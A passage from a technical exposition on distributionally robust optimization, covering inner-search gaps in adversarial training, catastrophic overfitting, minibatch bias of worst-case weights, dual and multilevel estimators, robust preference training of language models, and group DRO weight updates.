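env(θ − ηg)   ≤   env(θ) − (η/2)‖∇env(θ)‖² + 2Hηε + Hη²‖g‖²
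```

Summing over T steps, with the best constant step size η, yields

```
average of ‖∇env‖²   ≤   4G·√(HΔ/T)  +  4Hε
```

where G bounds the length of the gradients and Δ is how far the envelope starts above the minimum of φ. Chi Jin, Praneeth Netrapalli and Michael Jordan introduced this style of argument for minimax problems in 2020. It needs no concavity in z, but it does assume a loss that is smooth in θ.

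More training steps do not reduce the term 4Hε. With H = 1 and ε = 0.01, it equals 0.04, so after a long run the bound guarantees a typical envelope gradient of at most about 0.2 and a nearly stationary point within a distance of about 0.1.

### Adversaries that are generative models

Convergence theorems for two recent methods depend on the inner gap in the same way. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, let the adversary choose among the distributions that a diffusion model can generate. (A diffusion model produces data by removing noise in many small steps.) To keep the generated data realistic, they limit the diffusion model's own training loss on the real data. If each round of training uses n generated examples, their bound is

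```
average of ‖∇env‖²   ≤   4Hε  +  V₁/√n  +  V₂/√T
```

with constants V₁ and V₂. Wen and Yang also derive a bound on ε that shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of inner steps. However, the proof assumes that at every inner step the adversary exactly maximises the loss minus a penalty for breaking the limit. That is itself a search over the weights of a neural network, with many local maxima. More inner steps improve the size of the penalty, but the proof does not show that they lead to the highest peak.

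Their experiments forecast the carbon intensity of electricity, with the adversary taking 10 inner steps per round. The mean squared error on data from other years and regions was 0.0163, compared with 0.0271 for a model fine-tuned on ordinary diffusion-generated data and 0.0450 for standard training. The adversary clearly helped, but these figures measure forecasting error, not ε.

In *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Li and Jin (2026) use a generator as the adversary and limit its Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed transport distance that needs only samples, from the original generator. Their theorem explicitly assumes an oracle that returns a global maximiser of the penalised inner problem. They note that an approximate oracle adds its average error to the bound on the inner gap, and that their algorithm generally aims only for an approximate stationary point.

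The theorem also requires a loss that is convex in the decision. Even with a perfect oracle, its bound includes a term of 2c, where c is Zhang and colleagues' upper bound on how much any permitted adversary can change the average loss. But a decision that ignores the adversary and minimises the ordinary loss, measured on the original generator's samples, is also within 2c of the best worst-case loss. Its worst-case loss is at most c above its ordinary loss, which is no higher than the ordinary loss of the best robust decision, and that is at most c above the best worst-case loss. The theorem therefore does not show that solving the inner problem helps.

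The experiments are better evidence. In a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians, the robust plan led to collisions in 11 of 200 tasks, compared with 22 for the ordinary plan. The robust plan reached the goal in 195 tasks and the ordinary plan in all 200.

### When the search is stuck on one peak

The guarantees above need a small gap at every step of training. A gap that starts small can grow, because training lowers the loss at the peak the search has found and may raise it elsewhere. Suppose each search in the two-peak example starts from the previous answer, z = −1. This point remains a local maximum until θ reaches 1.985, so the search stays there. The table shows training with a learning rate of 0.1.

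| Step | θ | Loss the search reports | True worst-case loss | Inner gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.50 | 1.01 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.90 | 1.81 |

Someone who saw only the reported loss would think that training was going well.

Mądry and colleagues defend training on local maxima. Any local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller part of the ball, so Danskin's theorem applies to an adversary restricted to that part, and training still makes progress against this weaker adversary. The run in the table fits this argument, because every step lowers the worst-case loss against an adversary restricted to negative z. However, the loss against the full adversary nearly doubles.

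The defence does work under a stronger condition. Let S be a fixed set of points that the search can reach, and let φ_S(θ) be the highest loss in S. If φ_S is within ε of φ for every θ, a model θ_S that minimises φ_S is also within ε of the best possible worst-case loss:

```
φ(θ_S)  ≤  φ_S(θ_S) + ε  ≤  φ_S(θ⋆) + ε  ≤  φ(θ⋆) + ε
```

Random starting points make this condition more plausible. In the two-peak example, the valley floor is at z = −(θ + 0.005)/1.99, and a search from a uniformly random point climbs to the peak on its side of the floor. The gradient averaged over starting points is (θ + 0.005)/1.99, which has the right sign everywhere and is zero at the true minimiser, but is much too small elsewhere (0.25 instead of 1 at θ = 0.5). The example is favourable because equally many starting points lead to each peak when their losses tie. A high but narrow peak would have little effect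 on the average.

Mądry and colleagues looked for such peaks by running PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, without outliers. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped between them. The ReLU example has the same pattern of many distant peaks of similar height. These results are good evidence that ε is small, but not that the gradient is accurate. Mądry and colleagues also concede that isolated higher peaks may exist.

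Longer searches do find more errors. Their robust network for handwritten digits was 93.2% accurate under the search used in training, which took 40 PGD steps from one starting point. Its accuracy fell to 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, so the training search missed more than a third of the errors that the longer search found.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The search can fail almost completely with FGSM. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and allowed each pixel to change by up to 8/255. The table gives the networks' test accuracies in percent, both for the checkpoint that did best on validation data and for the last one. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

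| Attack at test time | FGSM training, best | FGSM training, last | PGD training, best | PGD training, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.96 | 75.43 | 83.71 | 83.21 |
| FGSM | 94.26 | 94.22 | 51.98 | 47.39 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 42.64 | 1.49 | 46.74 | 39.90 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 42.66 | 1.62 | 45.91 | 39.45 |
| APGD | 41.56 | 0.00 | 44.36 | 42.62 |

The fall from 42.64% to 1.49% is an example of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network stays accurate against the one-step attack used in training but loses nearly all its accuracy against stronger attacks. The accuracy under FGSM does not show this fall, as it is 94% at both checkpoints, which is higher than the accuracy on unaltered images. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the network may be able to infer the label from the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues describe this effect, known as label leaking, and attribute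 it to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces.

Curvature in the loss alone can make a one-step search miss the maximum. Suppose the loss is 4z(1 − z) along the line from an image, at z = 0, to its FGSM perturbation, at z = 1. The slope at the image is 4, so FGSM takes a full step to z = 1, where the loss is 0 again. Half that step would have reached the peak loss of 1 at z = 0.5. Training on the point at z = 1 does not lower that peak.

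The risk is smaller for small perturbations. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss is then often close to linear across the ball, so FGSM and PGD produce similar examples. This may be why the ImageNet networks trained with FGSM and those trained with PGD were almost equally accurate under AutoAttack.

### What the stationarity measure can detect

FOSC, the measure of Wang and colleagues, is the largest gain that a linear approximation of the loss predicts for any permitted move. It would detect the FGSM failure in the curved example. At z = 1 the slope is −4, so the approximation predicts a gain of 4 from moving back to z = 0. A value this far from zero shows that the search has not converged.

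Wang and colleagues divided PGD examples from CIFAR-10 into 20 groups by their FOSC. As FOSC approached zero, the network's accuracy fell and its loss rose, both roughly linearly. They also compared networks trained with 20 PGD steps of different sizes. Those trained with steps of r/2 or r/4 were the most robust and had FOSC values more concentrated near zero, although the distributions of the loss were almost the same in every run.

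FOSC also helps explain why weak attacks are sufficient early in training. PGD examples had much lower FOSC values at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so the inner problem is easy at first and becomes harder. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs made PGD converge better later, raising the share of late examples with a FOSC below 0.1 from under 30% to over 35%. A short period of FGSM at the start can therefore help, even though using FGSM throughout training can ruin a network.

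But FOSC can be zero at a low peak as well as a high one. In the two-peak example it is zero at both z = 1 and z = −1, and it stays zero throughout the stuck run while the inner gap grows to 1.81. In the ReLU example it is zero at all 2ⁿ corners.

A very flat loss can also make FOSC misleading, because FOSC is proportional to the size of the gradient in z. If a classifier is almost 100% confident in the correct class everywhere near an image, FOSC is close to zero even at the unaltered image, before the search begins.

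The benefit of training with FOSC also depends on the attack used to measure it. On the large network, the FOSC schedule's gain was 2.9 percentage points under 20-step PGD but only about 0.5 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximises a different function of the network's scores.

### Restarts and stronger attacks

A stronger search gives a lower bound on the inner gap ε. If it finds a point whose loss is 0.5 higher than the loss at the point used in training, then ε is at least 0.5. Running a stronger search on a sample of training images after each epoch would reveal both the stuck search and the FGSM collapse. However, failing to find a point with higher loss does not prove that ε is small.

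How much restarts help depends on the fraction of starting points that lead to the worst peak. If a random start leads there with probability p, then m independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. With p = 1/4, as in the small ReLU example, 20 starts all miss it only 0.3% of the time. With p = 1%, they all miss it 82% of the time, and a 95% chance of reaching it takes 299 starts.

Restarting one method also repeats its weaknesses. AutoAttack therefore combines four different attacks, one of which uses no gradients and can still work when the loss is flat. Robey and colleagues compared AutoAttack with a single attack that needs less computation and targets each wrong class separately. They tested both on nine leading CIFAR-10 models from 2021 to 2023. The single attack used 30 steps and one start, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts. The most robust model was 70.75%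 accurate under the single attack and 70.69% under AutoAttack, and the difference was at most 0.15 percentage points for any of the nine models. AutoAttack already includes a similar attack, so its other three attacks and additional computation found very few new errors.

Ten-step PGD is less reliable. At its best checkpoint, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 was 46.74% accurate under the ten-step attack but only 43.64% accurate under an attack that targets each wrong class separately. Ten-step PGD, the usual search in training, therefore missed errors on at least 3% of the test images. The lower figure is still an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, because every attack in these comparisons can miss a higher local maximum of the loss.

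## Worst-case weights by formula, and the bias of computing them on a minibatch

When an adversary reweights the data, its objective is linear in the weights, or concave once a penalty applies, so every local maximum is also a global one. Given the loss of every training example, a formula or a short numerical search finds the exact maximiser. The inner gap is then zero, and Danskin's theorem gives the exact gradient. But a training step usually computes losses for only a small random batch, and applying the same formula to the batch gives the gradient of a different objective.

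### From losses to weights

The simplest case is a KL penalty with price τ. Let pᵢ be the training share of example i and ℓᵢ its loss. The adversary solves

```
maximise over q:   Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ  −  τ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)        with Σ qᵢ = 1
```

At the maximum, log(qᵢ/pᵢ) must equal ℓᵢ/τ plus a constant, and the constant makes the weights sum to one:

```
qᵢ = pᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / S,      where S = Σ pⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ)
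```

Substituting these weights into the objective cancels the losses and leaves φ = τ log S. This expression contains no adversary, so its gradient provides a direct check of Danskin's theorem:

```
∇φ  =  τ · (1/S) · Σ pᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/τ) · ∇ℓᵢ/τ  =  Σ qᵢ ∇ℓᵢ
```

Danskin's theorem gives the same sum in one step, because it holds the weights fixed and the penalty does not depend on θ. All the weight moves to the largest loss as τ falls towards zero, and the weights return to p as τ grows.

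Under the CVaR rule, the gradient is the mean gradient over the worst fraction α of the data. For a chi-square ball, an example's weight is proportional to how far its loss exceeds a threshold b:

```
qᵢ = pᵢ max(0, ℓᵢ − b) / Σ pⱼ max(0, ℓⱼ − b)
```

Raising b concentrates the weights on the highest losses and increases their divergence from p. A one-dimensional search therefore finds the b at which the divergence equals the radius ρ. The table applies all three rules to the first translation model, whose losses are 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1.

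| Adversary | Weights | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, τ = 1 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | 0.68 |
| CVaR, α = 2/3 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chi-square ball, ρ = 0.1 (b = −0.62) | 0.23, 0.23, 0.54 | 0.64 |

The CVaR weights are not unique here. The two easy languages tie at the cut-off, so the adversary can split their combined 0.50 in any way. The other two rules treat tied examples equally.

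*Unbiased Gradient Estimation for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Ghosh and Squillante, 2020) uses Danskin's theorem to justify the gradient for the chi-square ball and similar sets. Its proposition requires a very small radius, below 1/(N − 1) in the chi-square case, but its experiments use 0.1. This mismatch is harmless because, at radius 0.1 in the paper's notation, which omits the factor ½, the weights are unique unless about 91% of the examples tie for the highest loss.

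### The objective that minibatches minimise

Suppose half of a large dataset has loss 0 and half has loss 1. The worst-half loss, CVaR at α = ½, is 1. In a batch of one example, the worst-half loss is that example's loss, so its expected value is 0.5. In a batch of two, it is the larger loss, which is 1 unless both losses are 0, so the expected value is 0.75. In a batch of four, the worst half averages 0 with probability 1/16, 0.5 with probability 4/16 and 1 with probability 11/16, so the expected value is 0.8125.

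For an even batch size m, the expected value is 1 - C(m, m/2)/2^(m+1), where C(m, m/2) is the number of ways to choose half the batch. The next table compares this model with a second model whose loss is 0.9 on every example.

| Batch size | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.902 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Full data | 1.00 | 0.90 |

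The second model is more robust, but training with batches of four favours the first. Each step uses the exact gradient of its batch's worst-case loss, so on average the steps minimise the expected batch worst case, φₘ, instead of φ. Training longer with the same batch size does not correct this. At a batch size of one, the only possible weight is 1, so φₘ is the ERM objective for every reweighting set.

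The bias is always downward because averaging the worst-case weights over all possible batches of size m gives a weighting of the full dataset that satisfies the full-data constraint and has loss exactly φₘ. Under CVaR, an example gets at most 1/(αm) in a batch and appears in a fraction m/N of the batches, so its average weight is at most 1/(αN), the full-data cap. For chi-square and KL balls, the divergence is convex, so the averaged weights stay inside the ball. The maximum over all permitted weightings is therefore at least φₘ. With batches of four, the average weighting puts 13/16 of the weight on the high-loss half of the data, while the full-data worst-case weighting puts all of it there.

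### How quickly the bias shrinks

Levy and colleagues bound this error for chi-square and CVaR adversaries. For losses between 0 and 1, their bounds, without constant factors, are as follows.

| Adversary | Bound on the bias with batches of m |
|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | 1/√(αm) |
| Chi-square ball of radius ρ | √((1 + ρ)·log m / m) |
| Chi-square penalty with price λ | 1/(λm) |

The error in the half-and-half example is close to 0.4/√m, which matches the CVaR rate, so halving it takes a batch four times as large. The error shrinks this slowly because there is a wide gap between the losses at the cut-off. If the losses are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error is 1/(4(m + 1)), or 0.05 for a batch of four, compared with 0.19 in the example. Levy and colleagues prove the 1/m rate for losses without such gaps.

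The bias shrinks faster with batch size under a penalty because, if no weight reaches zero, the penalised worst case equals the mean loss plus the variance divided by 2λ. A batch of m underestimates the variance by a fraction 1/m on average, so the bias is the variance divided by 2λm. In the half-and-half example with λ = 1, the full-data value is 0.625 and the expected value for batches of four is 0.594. The penalty reduces both the bias and the adversary's influence.

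A KL penalty can have a far larger bias when high losses are rare. Suppose one example in 1,000 has loss 1, the rest have loss 0, and τ = 0.1. On the full data, the rare examples get 96% of the weight and φ is 0.31. The exponential formula is exact in every batch, but a batch of ten contains a rare example only about 1% of the time, so the expected batch value is 0.008. With batches of 1,000, the expected value is still only about 0.22.

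### Multilevel estimators

A large batch reduces the bias at the cost of more computation per step. Multilevel Monte Carlo gets the same reduction, on average, from batches that are usually small. It writes the large-batch gradient as a small-batch gradient plus a series of corrections:

```
correction at level j   =   gradient on a batch of 2ʲ
                            −  average of the gradients on its two halves

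estimate   =   small-batch gradient  +  (correction at a random level J) / P(J)
```

The method computes each gradient with the worst-case weights for its own batch or half-batch. In the half-and-half example, the corrections to the loss are 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.051 for batches of two, four and eight. The starting value of 0.5 plus the full series of corrections equals 1. The method computes only one correction per step and divides it by the probability of choosing it, so each correction gets its proper weight in the long run.

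Levy and colleagues halve the probability at each level and stop at a maximum batch size. Each level needs twice as many examples as the one below, so every level adds the same expected number of examples. Reproducing the expected gradient of a batch of 4,096 takes about 13 examples per step on average. The variance also grows with the number of levels, because dividing by a small probability magnifies the rare large corrections. For CVaR, the variance is roughly proportional to log(m)/α. On hardware that processes hundreds of examples at once, computing time falls by a smaller factor than the number of examples.

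With these methods, the number of gradient evaluations needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the size of the training set. For CVaR, the number grows in proportion to 1/α, whereas earlier guarantees grew with 1/α². These results assume losses convex in θ. In experiments on MNIST and ImageNet, Levy and colleagues' algorithms were 9 to 36 times more efficient than methods that use the full dataset at every step.

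Ghosh and Squillante remove the bias completely by letting the largest batch be the whole dataset. Each level is r times as likely as the one before it, and a smaller r reduces computation but increases variance. Each level's expected computation is about 2r times the previous level's, so the total stays bounded for r below ½, however large N is. If doubling the batch halves the correction, the squared correction falls by a factor of four, and dividing by the probability makes each level's contribution to the variance 1/(4r) times the previous level's. The total variance then stays bounded for r above ¼.

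Ghosh and Squillante use r = 2^(−3/2) ≈ 0.35, the geometric mean of the two limits. A step then needs about five examples on average, but occasionally all N. For CVaR in general, no choice of r bounds both the variance and the computation, because the square of the correction may only halve at each level. Bounding the variance then requires r above ½, while bounding the computation requires r below ½. This is why both grow logarithmically in Levy and colleagues' version.

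Ghosh and Squillante measured a small benefit from removing the bias when they trained linear classifiers with a chi-square radius of 0.1. On 5,830 protein sequences, the bias did no visible harm with fixed-size batches, while the unbiased estimator was hindered by its variance. On 804,414 Reuters news articles, fixed-size batches converged to a worse solution, and the unbiased method found a good one faster than the main competing method. That method also eventually removes the bias, by enlarging the batch by 0.1% at each step until it contains the full dataset.

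| | Unbiased estimator | Growing batches | ERM tuned by cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error, protein data | 6.1% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Test error, Reuters | 5.5% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Processor time, Reuters (seconds) | 441 | 543 | 701,843 |

ERM took very long because its models were trained repeatedly to choose a penalty on large parameters. Of the two robust methods, the unbiased estimator took 19% less time on Reuters than growing the batch, but its mean test error was higher on all 14 datasets, often by more than a percentage point. For problems of this size, growing the batch looks like the better choice unless computation is very limited.

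### Replacing the adversary with one number

Duality offers a way to avoid both the inner search and the batch bias. The maximum over N weights equals a minimum over a single number b. For CVaR,

```
φ(θ)  =  min over b of   b  +  (1/α) · average of max(0, ℓᵢ(θ) − b)
```

In the half-and-half example, every b between 0 and 1 gives b + 2 × ½ × (1 − b) = 1, the correct worst-half loss. For a divergence penalty with price λ, the same approach gives

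```
φ(θ)  =  min over b of   b  +  λ · average of ψ*((ℓᵢ(θ) − b)/λ)
```

where ψ* is a convex function determined by the divergence. Training minimises over θ and b together. For fixed θ and b, the right-hand side is an ordinary average over examples, so a random batch gives an unbiased gradient. If each batch chose its own best b, the bias would return. The average of the batch minima cannot exceed the minimum of the average, which is a second proof that the error is downward.

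The adversary's weights still appear in the derivatives. The method multiplies example i's gradient by the slope of ψ* at (ℓᵢ − b)/λ. At the best b, these factors average to one and equal qᵢ/pᵢ, the worst-case weights divided by the training shares. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the gradient in θ at any best b is the gradient of φ. This is Danskin's formula for a minimum, and it holds under their smoothness assumptions even when several values of b tie for best.

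The inner search disappears, but the joint objective can be much harder to optimise than the individual losses. Jin and colleagues give the example of a loss that, when θ is large, is close to θ² + 2 for half the data and θ² − 2 for the other half. Each loss has a curvature of about 2. With a chi-square penalty, λ = 1 and b held at 0, the dual objective grows like θ⁴/4. At θ = 10, its curvature is about 300, and the gradient from a single example differs from the mean by about 20. A learning rate suited to the original loss would be far too large there, and the curvature and the noise both grow without limit as θ grows.

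The extra curvature comes mainly from holding b fixed. If b is optimal for each θ, the worst-case loss in this example is close to θ² + 1, whose curvature is again 2. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Large-Scale Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove more generally that the curvature in b has a fixed bound, and that the bound on the curvature in θ grows only with the size of the slope in b. That slope is one minus the average weight factor, so it is small when b is nearly correct. A method that keeps b up to date therefore avoids the steepest regions.

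Jin and colleagues treated θ and b as one vector and controlled the steps by averaging recent gradients and dividing the average by its length. Their method finds a point where the gradient of φ has length at most ε, using a number of example gradients proportional to 1/ε⁴, the usual rate for smooth non-convex training. Zhang and colleagues updated b first and then θ, with a cap on the length of the θ step. This simpler method has the same rate. A version that reuses earlier gradients to reduce noise needs a number proportional to only 1/ε³, so halving ε multiplies the work by 8 instead of 16. Both methods also performed better than that of Jin and colleagues in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

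Both analyses require ψ* to have bounded curvature, which rules out two common adversaries, CVaR and the KL penalty. For CVaR, ψ* has a kink, and for the KL penalty it is an exponential, whose curvature is unbounded. Jin and colleagues replace CVaR with a smoothed version, for which ordinary stochastic gradient descent achieves the 1/ε⁴ rate. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also covers smoothed CVaR and extends convergence results to sets with a hard radius, with an amount of computation per step that does not depend on dataset size.

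For the KL penalty, the rare-loss example shows how the dual replaces bias with variance. The best b is 0.31, and the weight factor is exp((ℓᵢ − b)/τ), which is about 0.04 for an ordinary example and 957 for a rare one. The steps are correct on average, but nearly all of the signal comes from occasional, very large ones. Capping those steps stabilizes training but brings back part of the bias.

### Preference training of language models

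Several recent methods apply these formulas to training language models on human preferences. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. The model learns from the loss

```
ℓ = −log σ(h)
h = β · [ log(π_θ/π_ref) of the preferred response  −  log(π_θ/π_ref) of the rejected response ]
```

where π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and a fixed reference model assign to a response, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The margin h is positive when training has shifted the model towards the preferred response. The people who use a model may have different preferences from those who labelled the data, so a robust version minimises the worst-case loss over a set of preference distributions.

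Xu and colleagues developed two such versions in 2025, WDPO with a Wasserstein ball and KLDPO with a KL ball. Dong's 2026 survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists their work among the main applications of DRO. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) apply the same two sets and a chi-square ball to REBEL, a method that replaces the DPO loss with a squared error. For two responses to the same prompt, REBEL compares the scaled change in their log-probabilities with the difference between their reward-model scores. Sahu and Wells call the robust family DRO-REBEL. Each of the three sets leads to a different calculation.

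With a KL ball, training multiplies each pair's gradient by an exponential weight. Computing and normalising these weights on a minibatch introduces the downward bias described above. Fixing τ replaces the ball with a penalty, so the effective radius changes as the losses change. The chi-square version solves a one-dimensional dual problem for the threshold and has the same bias if it solves that problem separately on each batch.

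For a Wasserstein ball of small radius r, the calculation replaces the worst case by its linear approximation. For order 2, this is

```
worst-case loss   ≈   average loss  +  r · √( average of ‖gradient of ℓ in z‖² )
```

Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so z has to be a numerical representation of the preference pair. The approximation needs no search, and its gradient matches the one given by Danskin's theorem to first order in r. Differentiating the penalty with respect to θ gives the same correction as moving z a distance r uphill, holding it fixed, and expanding the gradient at the new point.

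The approximation's accuracy depends on the radius r. Suppose the adversary can lower the margin of one DPO pair from h = 0 by up to r. At r = 0.1, the true worst-case loss is 0.744 and the approximation gives 0.743. At r = 1, the true value is 1.31 and the approximation gives 1.19.

Label errors create a different problem that exact weights would not solve. If the model is confident in the correct response, with h = 3, the DPO loss is 0.05, but it rises to 3.05 if an annotator swapped the two responses. With τ = 1, the swapped pair gets exp(3) ≈ 20 times the weight, so if 5% of the pairs have swapped labels, they receive about 51% of the total weight. Because a KL adversary's weights depend only on the loss, they don't distinguish a neglected group of users from a set of mistakes. Sahu and Wells themselves list noisy preference data as a weakness of standard training.

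Sahu and Wells report that WDPO and KLDPO improved alignment when user preferences shifted. They tested DRO-REBEL on two benchmarks from that earlier work, one on emotional content and one with several reward objectives, and on a separate dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. DRO-REBEL outperformed the earlier robust methods and non-robust ones on mixtures of preferences absent from training, across model sizes and amounts of data.

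These results are good evidence that the methods are useful, but not that their weights are close to the true worst case. DRO-REBEL's advantage over WDPO and KLDPO may come partly from its regression loss, which they don't use. Comparing it with ordinary REBEL isolates the effect of robustness.

In the accompanying theory, Sahu and Wells prove that the squared estimation error in the parameters shrinks in proportion to d/n, for d parameters and n preference pairs, which matches the rate for non-robust training in favourable conditions. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the model's log-probabilities have a similarly simple form. Robustness therefore need not require much more data in that setting, but the theory does not bound the error from computing the weights on small batches of a large language model's training data.

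## Updating the adversary at every step or once an epoch

Computing the worst-case weights from scratch on each small batch biases training towards ERM. When the adversary chooses among a few groups, such as languages, a program can instead store the weights, or the losses that determine them, and update them during training. These methods differ in how often they update the weights and by how much. Few of their steps use the exact gradient that Danskin's theorem describes, so any guarantees they have depend partly on other arguments.

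### A small step for each player

Sagawa and colleagues train group DRO with a primal-dual update:

```
repeat:
    pick a group i at random, and an example (x, y) from it
    qᵢ ← qᵢ · exp( η_q · ℓ(θ; x, y) ),   then rescale q to sum to one
    θ  ← θ − η · qᵢ · (gradient of ℓ in θ at this example)
```

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have steady losses of 1.0 and 0.5. With η_q = 0.01, the weights are about 0.62 and 0.38 after 100 visits to each group. The adversary's best response would put all the weight on the first group immediately.

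The program never computes a maximiser, so Danskin's theorem does not say that these steps follow the gradient of φ. For losses convex in θ, the guarantee comes from game theory. Let θ̄ be the average of the parameters over T steps. Because L is convex in θ and linear in q,

```
φ(θ̄) − min φ   ≤   max over q of (1/T) Σₜ L(θₜ, q)   −   min over θ of (1/T) Σₜ L(θ, qₜ)
               =   (adversary's regret + model's regret) / T
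```

A player's regret is how much worse it did over the whole run than the best single choice in hindsight. With small enough gradient steps, both regrets grow only like √T, so the error shrinks like 1/√T. For m groups, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most

```
2m · √( 10·(R²G² + B² log m) / T )
```

where R bounds the length of θ, G the length of the gradients and B the losses.

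Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, reduce the dependence on m. They pick group i with probability qᵢ and divide its loss by qᵢ in the weight update, which keeps the update correct on average. For four groups, with losses between 0 and 1, gradient norms of at most 1 and parameters in a ball of diameter 1, the bound of Sagawa and colleagues guarantees an expected error of 0.1 after about 105,000 steps, and that of Soma and colleagues after about 2,400. A variant with a different weight update has a slightly better rate, and Soma and colleagues prove that no algorithm can beat it by more than a constant factor.

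Both guarantees concern the average θ̄, because the latest θ need not converge. In the example L = θz, if both players take simultaneous steps of size 0.1 near the solution at (0, 0), the pair (θ, z) spirals outwards, and each step increases its distance from the solution by about 0.5%. With smaller steps, the path is almost a circle, and the average of its points is close to the solution. Averaging the parameters has no such guarantee for neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Sagawa and colleagues rely on experiments for neural networks, in which their algorithm's running time was within 5% of ordinary training's.

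### Best responses to remembered losses

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren et al., 2019) uses a hybrid schedule in which the model takes one gradient step and the adversary then computes a full best response. The adversary reweights topics within a CVaR set, because reweighting single sentences was too conservative and could favour invalid sentences over valid ones. The hybrid is close to the loop that Danskin's theorem justifies, except that the best response uses stored average losses instead of current ones. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They consider gradual weight changes important for both stability and their convergence proof.

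Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, apply the same idea to single examples with a KL penalty of price τ = 1/β:

```
repeat:
    draw a batch, choosing example i with probability proportional to exp(β · stored lossᵢ)
    compute the current losses of the examples in the batch
    wᵢ ← exp( β · (current lossᵢ − stored lossᵢ) ), clipped to a fixed range     (optional)
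    replace the stored losses of these examples with the current ones
    take a gradient step on the mean of wᵢ · ℓᵢ over the batch
```

If every stored loss were current, the batch gradient would on average equal the gradient of the penalised worst-case loss. The correction wᵢ compensates for an outdated loss only after the program has drawn the example, which is a serious limitation when β is large. At β = 100, an example with a stored loss 0.1 below another's is about 22,000 times less likely to enter the batch. If its loss then rises, the stored value may stay outdated for a long time. Fidon and colleagues point out that such an example becomes more likely to be drawn as other losses fall, which eventually corrects the error.

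They prove that, for sufficiently wide ReLU networks and small learning rates, the method without the correction reaches a point with a small gradient. Their main experiment, on outlining brain tumours in MRI scans, used the correction with β = 100. They aimed to reduce the number of poor results, measured by the interquartile range of the Dice score (the overlap with an expert's outline, in percent). On 125 test cases, the method narrowed the range for the tumour core from ERM's 17.5 to 15.2 with plain gradient descent, and from 14.3 to 12.5 with momentum. Adding momentum to ERM narrowed the range more than the adversary did, from 17.5 to 14.3. At β = 1,000, mean and median scores fell below those of ERM.

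*Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) takes several small adversary steps for each model step. Its models predict the time until an event such as death, using a loss that compares patients with one another. That loss is not linear in the weights, so the usual formulas do not apply. The paper also uses a second set of weights to discount patients whose high losses may come from bad data. With this addition, training was stable in simulations with outliers, while chi-square DRO was unstable. Updating the adversary more often would not fix that instability, because outliers have high losses under an exact best response too.

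### Fixed weights for a whole epoch

Zhou and colleagues revise the weights much less often. Their method, iterated best response, is an epoch-level update:

```
q ← p                                  (the languages' shares of the training data)
for each epoch:
    draw a new training set in which language i has share qᵢ
    for each example, from some language i:
        take an ordinary gradient step on θ
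        L̂ᵢ ← 0.1 · (loss on this example) + 0.9 · L̂ᵢ
    q ← the weights in the chi-square ball that maximise Σ qᵢ (L̂ᵢ − bᵢ)
```

The baseline bᵢ is the loss of an ERM model on language i, so the adversary puts more weight on languages where the new model does worse than the ERM model. The last line finds the threshold in the chi-square formula by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval containing it. This takes almost no time for a few languages.

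The running averages L̂ᵢ are fairly current, since the last 22 updates carry 90% of the weight in each. The weights q, however, stay fixed until the epoch ends. Only the first step of an epoch can use the gradient that Danskin's theorem describes, and only if the running losses are accurate. At a later model θ′, with best weights q⋆, the error in the gradient is

```
‖ Σ (qᵢ − q⋆ᵢ) ∇Lᵢ(θ′) ‖   ≤   (weight that would have to move from q to q⋆)
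                               × (largest distance between two groups' gradients)
```

Stale weights are therefore harmless when the groups' gradients agree. When they disagree, the error depends on how quickly the best weights change. Under a KL penalty with price τ, a change of at most δ in each group's loss moves at most δ/(2τ) of the weight. For a chi-square ball of radius ρ, as long as no weight reaches zero, the best weights are

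```
q⋆ᵢ = pᵢ · ( 1 + √(2ρ) · (Lᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation) )
```

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group losses under the training shares. These weights change slowly when the losses are far apart, but can swing widely when all the losses are nearly equal.

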